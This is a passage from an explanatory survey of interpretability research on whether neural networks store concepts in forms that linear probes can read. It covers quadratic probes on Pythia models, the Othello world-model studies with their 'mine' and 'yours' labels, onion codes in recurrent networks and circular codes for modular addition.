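The theorem excludes fewer probes than it seems to. It holds exactly only at the output layer, and Lee and Kondor accept that the middle layers may have other symmetries, which would allow other probes. Small neural networks also pass the coordinate test, because a neuron applied to $Ah+b$ is equivalent to another neuron applied to $h$. They fail only the requirement that the sum of two members of the family also belongs to the family, and rank-1 probes fail it too, since the sum of two products is not usually a single product. A better reason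 to favor the rank-1 probe is that it takes little compute and covers the simplest kind of relation that a linear probe misses.

Lee and Kondor tested it on subject–verb agreement in three Pythia models. They trained 30 linear probes for basic grammatical properties such as part of speech, number and tense. They ran all 30 on both the subject and the verb, then trained a second probe to predict from the resulting 60 scores whether the two words agreed in number. The table shows the AUROC for three types of second probe.

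| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The linear probe did better than chance, presumably because singular and plural words were not equally common. The full quadratic probe scored about 8 points below the rank-1 probe, even though it can represent every rank-1 probe exactly. It had overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data. Linear and bilinear probes on the raw activation vectors scored even lower, 20 to 32 points below the rank-1 probe on the 60 scores.

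Lee and Kondor always paired a subject with a verb from a different sentence so that the probes couldn't exploit which sentence a word came from. Pythia had therefore never processed the two words together and could not have worked out whether they agreed. The rank-1 probe reached 0.955 by finding each word's grammatical number and comparing the two itself. The method worked, but someone who saw only the score might easily conclude that the model represents agreement.

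Another of their experiments has a similar limitation. In Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, decoding the XOR of two stated facts required a probe of degree 2, and decoding the parity of three facts required degree 3, at every layer tested. But the probes' only inputs were three scores, one per fact. If the models also stored the XOR along a separate direction, as LLaMA-2-13B appears to, these probes could not have found it. The result therefore mostly confirms the algebra of XOR and shows less about how Pythia stores information.

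### Does the architecture force concepts into linear form?

Neurons and output layers compute weighted sums of their inputs, so one might expect training to store concepts in a form that weighted sums can read. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* supports this with a theorem that any feature the model decodes through a linear part of the network must occupy the same subspace in every context. If the readout $w \cdot h$ gives the same value in two contexts, the difference between the two activation vectors is perpendicular to $w$, so only the component along $w$ affects the readout. But the theorem assumes that a linear readout can decode the feature, so it doesn't show that this is true of every feature a model uses.

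In a more informative experiment from the same paper, a two-layer transformer was trained on division modulo 97 with a small neural network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% validation accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs too.

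This supports the idea that a linear readout pushes its input activations towards a linear form, and that a network without one can use other forms. In an ordinary transformer, however, only the final activations go straight into a linear output layer. Middle-layer activations go into feed-forward layers, which are nonlinear readouts much like the one in the experiment. According to the paper, its theorem also may not cover features that act through the comparison of keys and queries.

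Garg and colleagues study how many dimensions linear access requires. They distinguish two claims that often go by the same name. Under linear representation, the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Under linear accessibility, a weighted sum of the activations can recover each of those values. One does not guarantee the other. If at most $k$ of $m$ possible features are active at once, a network can represent them linearly in about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, provided any decoding method is allowed. Recovering them all with weighted sums requires close to $k^2\log m$ dimensions.

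The square comes from interference. A probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, and in the worst case up to $k$ of these errors add together. To keep the total below $\epsilon$, each error must be below about $\epsilon/k$, and fitting in many directions this close to perpendicular requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2$. Doubling the number of simultaneously active features roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for general decoding but quadruples the number needed for linear decoding.

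When a model is short of dimensions, superposition can make a linear probe fail in this way. But the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model can store many features without losing linear access to them.

Both papers deal with a single readout step, but a transformer has dozens of layers. In the two-neuron XOR circuit above, one neuron responds when both facts hold and the other when neither does. Neither neuron tracks the XOR by itself, but their sum does, so a linear probe that finds nothing before the layer can succeed right after it. If the model uses the XOR only as part of a larger decision, a feed-forward layer can compute that decision directly, without the XOR ever appearing in linear form.

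Attention can also combine information in several steps across layers. Suppose a prompt reads, "Anna's brother is Tom. Tom works at the bakery. Where does Anna's brother work?" One layer can bring "Tom" to the question, and the next can use "Tom" to find the bakery. Before the first step, a probe matched to a single head might find no connection between the question and the bakery, even though the next two layers will connect them. Garg and colleagues leave multi-layer computation and more sophisticated decoders as open problems.

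The architectural argument is convincing for the next token at the last layer, because the model must be able to read that token linearly. In the middle of the network, storing a concept linearly is convenient, especially if many later components need the concept, but the architecture doesn't require it.

### Why an unlimited probe proves nothing

Matching a probe to one layer may be too strict, but accepting any function that works also causes problems, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper studies causal abstraction, a stricter test than ordinary probing because it involves interventions. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, such as one that first checks whether two inputs are equal. An invertible function called an alignment map translates the activation vector into new coordinates, some of which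 supposedly hold the algorithm's intermediate variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, translates back and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of cases in which the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Most researchers require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that no two inputs produce the same activation vector and that every output is reachable from every layer. Since each activation vector identifies the whole input, a sufficiently complicated map can look up the input and fill the new coordinates with the values the algorithm requires. If those coordinates are altered, the map can translate them back into an activation vector that produces the required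 output, because every output is reachable. The fit then comes from the map, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network computes.

The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot solve the task. In one, Pythia models were given sentences about two named people and had to predict which one receives something. Only the 160M and 410M versions learned the task. Using nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues got perfect alignment with the proposed algorithm for models of every size with random weights. For the 410M model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, the most complex map scored over 80% when the network's weights were random.

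The paper also contains a partial reply. Its theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that the map can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. The learned map performed poorly when the names in the test sentences differed from those used in training. Testing on new material can therefore expose some of these empty successes, though an ordinary held-out test with familiar names did not. Linear maps also tracked the 410M model's real progress more closely than nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to count this as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

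The architectural bottleneck principle is another reply, but only when applied to a single component. Pythia-410m has 24 layers, so an intervention in the middle leaves about twelve after it. A probe matched to all of those layers could be deeper than the eight-layer map that aligned with a random network. The model's later layers are much more limited than such a probe because their weights are fixed, while the probe can learn whatever weights predict the label.

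### Positive results get weaker and null results stronger, up to a point

A richer probe, such as a quadratic one, can compute every function that a linear probe can, and others besides. If no quadratic probe can do better than chance, that rules out every encoding that a linear probe's failure would rule out, and many more. But the same flexibility makes a quadratic probe's success less informative, because the probe may have computed the concept from other information, as the agreement probe did.

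A richer probe can miss fewer concepts than a linear one but give more false alarms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model represents a certain concept. If the concept is present, a linear probe detects it 60% of the time and a richer probe 90% of the time. If it is absent, the linear probe gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the richer probe 30% of the time. A positive result then raises the probability that the concept is present to 92% for the linear probe but only 75% for the richer one. A null result lowers it to about 30% for the linear probe and 13% for the richer one.

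If every input has its own activation vector, a probe with no limit on what it can compute could recover anything the text determines, including things the model never worked out. Such a probe could fail only because of how it was trained. The most useful null results come from probes with a known limit, because a claim such as "no single attention head could read this here" can be true.

But even a limited probe has to be learned, and the number of weights rises quickly. For an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, a common size, the counts for a yes-or-no concept are roughly these:

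| Probe | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,096 |
| Rank-1 quadratic, product only | 8,200 |
| Rank-1 quadratic with its linear part | 12,300 |
| Neural network with 64 hidden neurons | 262,000 |
| Bilinear, matched to an attention head of size 128 | 1.05 million |
| Full quadratic | 8.4 million |
| Neural network with 16,384 hidden neurons | 67 million |

The full quadratic figure is $d(d+1)/2$ for the products of coordinates, plus 4,096 for the linear part. In the idealised case from the previous section, where $R^2$ is the number of examples divided by the number of directions, a full quadratic probe trained on 5,000 examples would have an $R^2$ of about 0.0006, even if the concept were a perfect product of two directions. The last row matches a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the activation vector, and few researchers could collect enough labelled examples to train such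 a probe from scratch.

Lee and Kondor ran into these limits with much smaller models. On Pythia-70m, with 512 numbers per activation vector, a full quadratic probe for singular and plural took 44 minutes to train, while a linear one took 38 seconds. The quadratic probe was no more accurate. At 768 numbers, training did not finish within their computing budget. They also compressed the activations to the 64 directions of greatest variation before fitting the quadratic probe. On Pythia-410m, that version scored 0.855 in balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes), well below the linear probe's 0.929, probably because the compression discarded some of the relevant directions.

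A rank-1 probe can still be hard to train, even though it has few weights. It has to learn two directions that are useful only in combination, and it can get stuck, whereas a linear probe has a single best fit that standard methods reliably find. Lee and Kondor trained each rank-1 probe from 30 to 50 random starting points and kept the best. In their comparison of several probes on combinations of grammatical features in Pythia-70m, the rank-1 probe averaged an AUROC of 0.985 and the linear probe 0.969. A small neural network with a similar number of weights averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.252, so some of its runs must have failed badly on labels that a linear probe could predict.

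In the invented example, suppose poor training cuts the richer probe's detection rate from 90% to 50% while its false alarm rate stays at 30%. A null result would then leave a 42% chance that the concept is present, compared with 30% after a null result from the plain linear probe.

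## Board state in Othello-playing transformers

Researchers have worked out in detail why a linear probe failed on a network trained to play the board game Othello. A nonlinear probe succeeded on the same activations, and a second group then found a different set of labels that a linear probe could predict. The rules of Othello determine the correct label for every probe, so the researchers could check each result.

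### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre tiles, and black moves first. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. All trapped discs then change colour. A filled tile never becomes empty, but its disc can change colour many times.

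Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable tiles had its own token, so the input was a sequence such as "C5, C6, …". The network received no information about the board, the rules, who had made each move, or which tiles were adjacent, such as C5 and C6. It had eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives its size as 25.3 million weights.

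After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For a version trained on about 140,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17%. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the random training set. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

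Whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, so a network this accurate very likely keeps some record of the board. Before probing, researchers rarely have such a good reason to expect that a concept is present.

### The linear probe fails and a two-layer probe succeeds

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty from the activation vector at the latest move. One kind was linear, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer, which they called a two-layer probe. They also ran both on a copy of the network with random weights. These are the error rates, in per cent, after each layer:

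| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Linear probe, random network | Two-layer probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

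The linear probe did much better than always guessing "empty", which is wrong 53% of the time. But it was only slightly more accurate on the trained network than on the randomly initialized one, so the result was close to null compared with that control.

The linear probe's error rates suggest that it was detecting whether tiles were empty, but not the colour of the discs. About 47% of tiles are empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on half of the other 53%, an error rate of about 26.5%. The linear probe's error rates on the random network start just above that. A tile outside the centre is filled exactly when its token has appeared in the move list, and even a random network preserves much of that information.

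Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the network instead stored only the moves, and the two-layer probe computed the board from them. In the control, the same probe's error stayed near 26% on the random network, which is evidence against this explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because random weights may scramble the order of the moves too badly for a small probe to use.

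The interventions are better evidence. Li and colleagues picked one tile and adjusted the activations in small steps until the two-layer probe's prediction for that tile changed. A single edit was not enough, because later layers brought in information from the unedited moves, so they repeated the edit at each following layer as the rest of the network ran. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

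The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for 1,000 positions that can arise in play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for another 1,000 that no legal game can produce. The network's predictions therefore depended on the information the probe decoded.

### The same network with different labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, again probed the network trained on random games. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, rather than black or white.

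| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe was slightly more accurate than the two-layer probe had been with the old ones. (Their control is less useful than Li and colleagues'. They report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network, less than the 47% or so that a constant answer of "empty" would earn, so that probe was probably badly fitted.)

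The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a tile's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer to turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method and 2.72 with no intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

The earlier interventions worked even though they relied on colour labels, because changing a disc from black to white at any given move also switches it between "mine" and "yours". The network's response would be the same under either description. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but it may not show which label describes it best.

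### Why a linear probe cannot read the colours

Code the relative label $r$ as +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", the turn $t$ as +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and the colour $c$ as +1 for black and −1 for white. Then

$$c = r \times t.$$

Suppose the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies with C6, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. Meanwhile, nothing happens to the black disc on E5:

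| Position | Next to move | $t$ | Relative label of E5 | $r$ | Colour of E5, $c = r \times t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After black plays C5 | white | −1 | yours | −1 | +1 (black) |
| After white plays C6 | black | +1 | mine | +1 | +1 (black) |

The disc on E5 keeps its color, but its relative label changes. The disc on D5 goes from black to white but is "yours" in both positions, because each time it belongs to the player who has just moved.

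A linear probe that reads the "mine" direction for E5 will get the colour right whenever black is about to move and wrong whenever white is. Adding a weight for the turn raises or lowers the score but doesn't reverse the meaning of "mine". With $r$ and $t$ as inputs, the probe has to compute the exclusive-or of two directions, as described earlier. A two-layer probe can do this with a few hidden neurons if its input also encodes whose turn it is.

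The probe therefore performed the nonlinear step. The formula implies that two linear colour probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, would both have succeeded, because within each group each colour always corresponds to the same relative label.

Chess fits this explanation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes on chess-playing transformers also succeeded only when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours". The probes in that line of work read the activations at the full stops in the written record of a game, where white is always about to move. "Mine" therefore always means white at those points, so probing for colour is no harder than probing for "mine" and "yours".

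Relative labels make sense for the network because the rule for legal moves refers only to the mover's discs and the opponent's. With these labels, the same neurons can check a move for either player. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others that attend only to the opponent's moves.

The network apparently did not store each tile's colour along its own direction, although LLaMA-2-13B appears to store many exclusive-ors that way. If the linear probe with 75% accuracy recognised every empty tile, it got the colour right for only about 53% of the discs, barely better than guessing. The network's activation vectors have 512 numbers, which leaves room for 64 more directions, so spare dimensions do not guarantee that a network will store such combinations linearly.

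### What the linear probe adds to the list of moves

*How High Is 0.6?* (Pranjal Garg, 2026) compared a linear colour probe, whose 75% accuracy may make it look as if it has found part of the board, with a classifier that never saw the network's activations. For each tile, the classifier received the move number, whether anyone had played there, who had and how long ago, but it did not work out which discs had since changed colour.

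| Labels | Classifier without activations | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| mine, yours, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear colour probe did worse than this classifier, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flipped discs. With relative labels, the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one.

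The linearity gap (the richer probe's score minus the linear probe's) was about 15 points for colour and essentially zero for the relative labels. A large gap can therefore come from the choice of label. It shows that the linear probe is missing something, but not whether to fix this with a richer probe or a better label.

The table also shows that a richer probe can make up for a badly chosen label, but may need many more examples to do so. Garg used only about 4,700 positions per tile, far fewer than the original studies. The nonlinear colour probe reached 89.2%, compared with 98.7% in Nanda and colleagues' table, while the linear probe for relative labels lost only about one point.

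### Was the encoding nonlinear?

Li and colleagues correctly found that a linear probe could not read the colours, but they wrongly inferred that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way, when it represents only colour that way. It would have been a worse mistake to conclude from the linear probe's failure that the network had no representation of the board. The two-layer probe's success ruled that out by showing that the information was there, although it also suggested the wrong form.

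Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also doubt that there is always one correct answer to whether a representation is linear. For example, a network that computes gravity might contain a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. Researchers could call this either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The Othello case is easier to decide because intervening on the "mine" and "yours" directions is so simple and effective, and because the rule for legal moves uses the same distinction.

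### Replications and extensions

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same results. Linear probes for colour were about 75% accurate at every layer, while accuracy for relative labels rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. Linear probes could also recover the relative labels from single-layer networks. Even the smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

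When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, edits to the middle layers changed the predictions as expected, but edits to the last two layers did not, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. Edits also failed in the one-layer networks. The researchers suggest that the full network no longer uses the board state by its last layers. In a one-layer network, only the output layer comes after the edit, and it computes a weighted sum, which probably isn't enough to determine legal moves from the board state.

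The network also has ways to find legal moves besides using the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Interventions on the board representation still worked in that half of the game, reducing average errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may combine several methods.

*MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to other versions of the rules. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in networks trained on each variant or on a mixture of games. The probes were less accurate in the mixed-game networks and in early layers.

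Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, so more than one architecture can learn Othello. Their evidence about internal representations is weaker, because they looked for linear maps between the final activations of pairs of models rather than probing for the state of the board. After mapping, the average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

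Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger support for an internal board than the earlier probing. But two models could resemble each other because both keep track of the moves, even if neither computes the board. The models they compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models trained on that many games made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time, so they are very unlikely to have shared an accurate record of the board and used it well.

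In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons that use the board. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests. The tests used the relative labels of the tiles, the latest move and the discs it had flipped. In one of the later layers, trees no more than four tests deep explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical rule was that one tile is empty, the next along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move on the empty tile legal.

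A neuron can compute such a rule by adding up three relative-label directions and applying a threshold. It can therefore use the board in the same linear form that the probe reads, without using the colours.

Singh and colleagues also silenced the neurons that matched a given pattern. For tiles outside the central 16, the probability of the affected move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. The effect is in the expected direction but small in absolute terms, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

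The linear description may itself be incomplete. A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, one for each combination of a tile and a label. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built these directions from a vector for each tile, a vector for each label and a shared map that combines them. Their probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights instead of 98,304. This shows that the 192 directions share a structure that separate linear probes would not reveal. It is not evidence that the board is encoded nonlinearly, because the probe's scores are still weighted sums of the activations.

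### What Othello cannot show about language

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, so researchers can be sure every label is correct, and a perfect probe score is possible in principle. Garg could not estimate the best achievable score for probes of language models, because predicting where a city is or whether a statement is true requires knowledge that the text does not contain. If a linear truth probe scores 70%, researchers often cannot tell how much of the 30-point shortfall comes from the probe, the labels, or information the model lacks.

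The network's nearly perfect play also gave researchers a reason to keep looking after the linear probe failed. A language model's behaviour seldom gives such a clear reason, so when a probe finds nothing, as with companies and their chief executives, it is harder to tell whether the model lacks the information or encodes it in a way the probe can't detect.

The right labels were also unusually easy to find. Othello's rules treat its two players alike, which makes "mine" and "yours" an obvious second guess. A language model might store a concept relative to the speaker, the topic or the question, and nobody has a complete list of the alternatives to try. Almost every prediction in Othello also depends on the board, so storing it in a convenient form is especially useful, whereas a language model uses most concepts only occasionally.

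One overturned null result doesn't show how often linear probes find nothing in language models due to badly chosen labels. Better labels also don't always help, because some other small networks encode concepts nonlinearly and nobody has found labels for those concepts that a linear probe can recover.

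## Small networks that learn nonlinear codes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat sequences of random symbols. The narrowest networks repeated the sequences almost perfectly, but neither a linear probe nor a small neural network could decode the sequences they stored.

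### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single activation vector, its hidden state, which it updates after every token. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state like this:

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is new content computed from the current token and the previous state, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The gate $z_t$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. At 0 the old value stays, and at 1 the new one replaces it.

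Each sequence had one to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker after which the network had to repeat the tokens. While repeating, the network received each token it had just produced as its next input. Networks with hidden states of 48 and 64 numbers repeated 95% and 97% of test sequences without error, and those with 128 to 1,024 numbers repeated essentially all of them correctly. When the marker arrives, the hidden state is the network's only record of the sequence, so it must encode both the tokens and their order.

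### Three hypotheses about the code

The researchers first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only that token changed.

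The second hypothesis was that each pair of neighbouring tokens has its own subspace. Storing pairs would help the network repeat a sequence, because it could find the token it had just produced and output the other token in the pair.

Neither of the first two hypotheses held for the narrowest networks, so the researchers looked at the gates. In a network of width 1,024, different groups of gates closed sharply at different positions, which fixed each token in its own coordinates. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token was added to the state with a smaller magnitude than the one before. This suggested the third hypothesis, that a token's direction encodes its identity and its magnitude encodes its position. They called this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

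The table gives success rates in per cent for edits based on each hypothesis, and for three probes of the hidden state at the end of the input.

| Width of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Edit: one subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit: onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
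| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Small neural network probe | 2 | 4 | 55 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At widths 48 and 64, only the onion account works. The paper's introduction describes the networks of width 128, 512 and 1,024 as storing tokens in position-specific linear subspaces, but its results don't support this at width 128, where edits to those subspaces succeeded 1% of the time. That network seems to fall somewhere between the two accounts.

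### A three-token sequence worked by hand

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy network that uses a pure onion code. It multiplies the first token's vector by 1, the second's by 0.4 and the third's by 0.16, then adds them up. Suppose the tokens are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0). The sequence B, A, C is stored as

$$1\,(0,1) + 0.4\,(1,0) + 0.16\,(-1,0) = (0.24,\ 1).$$

To decode it, the network scores each token by its dot product with the stored vector, outputs the highest scorer, and subtracts that token at the scale for its position:

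| Step | Stored vector | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.24, 1) | 0.24 | 1 | −0.24 | B | 1 × (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.24, 0) | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | A | 0.4 × (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−0.16, 0) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | C | 0.16 × (−1, 0) |

C has the lowest score until the network has removed both other tokens. The scaling factor has to be below 0.5 so that the later tokens together weigh less than the current one.

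For a linear probe with weights $w$, and token vectors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the score is

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot x_1 + 0.4\,w\cdot x_2 + 0.16\,w\cdot x_3.$$

Regardless of the weights, swapping one token for another in first position changes the score 6.25 times as much as the same swap in third position. If the tokens are random and independent, the best linear prediction of a token's vector has an $R^2$ of 0.84 for the first position, 0.13 for the second and 0.02 for the third. A researcher who probed only for the third token would report a nearly null result.

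Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call onion codes "patently non-linear". Reading the code is nonlinear, but the toy network writes it as a weighted sum of token vectors. In Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's terms, the code comes close to linear representation but lacks linear accessibility, and a linear probe tests only accessibility.

### Why the richer probe failed too

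The small neural network probe recovered only 4% of sequences at width 64. These scores must count whole sequences, because randomly guessing one token out of 30 would succeed 3% of the time. A probe that got half the tokens right would reproduce a six-token sequence less than 2% of the time, so the linear and neural network probes may well have decoded the first token or two, although they failed at the task that the network performs.

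The onion probe succeeded by following the procedure in the worked example, repeatedly classifying the strongest token and subtracting it at a learned scale. A newly trained copy of the GRU's decoder scored 98% when it received its previous output at each step, but only 25% without that feedback. The right procedure helped much more here than extra flexibility. A researcher who followed a failed linear probe with a standard small neural network would have had two null results even though the information was present.

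The evidence that the narrow networks use this code comes from the edits. To replace one token with another at position $j$, the researchers added the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied entry by entry by the scale

$$s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b,$$

where training sets $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ separately for each entry of the hidden state. This worked 87% of the time at width 64. When they fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, success fell to 21%.

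However, the onion edit also worked on the widest networks, where tokens have their own subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that, because every entry has its own decay rate, the edit can imitate groups of entries that freeze at different times. The edit's success alone therefore doesn't show which code a network uses, and the case for onions at widths 48 and 64 also depends on the linear edits failing there.

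### Width matters, but so does feedback

Csordás and colleagues checked whether linear edits can work on narrow networks by training GRUs that received only blank tokens while repeating the sequence. At width 64 these networks also solved the task, but they learned a largely linear code. The linear probe recovered 89% of sequences, and edits to pair subspaces succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 41% for onion edits.

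Two networks of the same width, trained on the same sequences, learned different codes. Peeling requires subtracting a specific token, and a network without feedback does not get that token as input. Narrow width seems to lead a network to learn an onion code only if the network can decode one.

According to the paper, small networks learn an onion code because it needs fewer directions than a linear code. A linear code has to distinguish every token in every position, which is 30 × 9 = 270 combinations (the paper's figure is 300), while an onion code needs 30 directions at different scales. At width 48, the onion network repeated 95% of sequences, and the network without feedback never learned the task that well.

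A narrow hidden state discourages a linear code but doesn't rule one out. A hidden state of 64 numbers has room for seven coordinates per position, and without noise, two would be enough, with the 30 tokens spaced around a circle like the weekdays. The narrow networks learned a nonlinear code instead, perhaps because crowding the tokens onto circles leaves very small margins between them.

### Modular addition: circles with a linear readout

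Small transformers trained on modular addition also learn codes that don't look like one direction per concept, but a linear probe can still read the answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and worked out its algorithm from the weights.

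The network's embeddings place each number on five circles. On each one, the number $a$ sits at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The attention and feed-forward layers then multiply coordinates to find the position of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

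$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc,$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. For any given $c$, the factors $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum of two coordinates, and a linear output layer can compute it. On a single circle the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network adds up the scores from all five circles, and numbers that are neighbours on one are usually far apart on others.

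The interventions fit this account closely. The map from the feed-forward neurons to the output scores depends almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the neurons' activity along those directions, the loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. Removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the loss from giving every answer the same probability.

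Whether a linear probe finds the sum depends on where in the network it is applied. A probe with one output per number would do well on the neurons' activations. Tested over all pairs, it would find no trace of the sum in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, for the same reason as in the exclusive-or example. That null result would be correct in one sense, because the network has not yet added the numbers at that stage.

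### What a linear output layer requires

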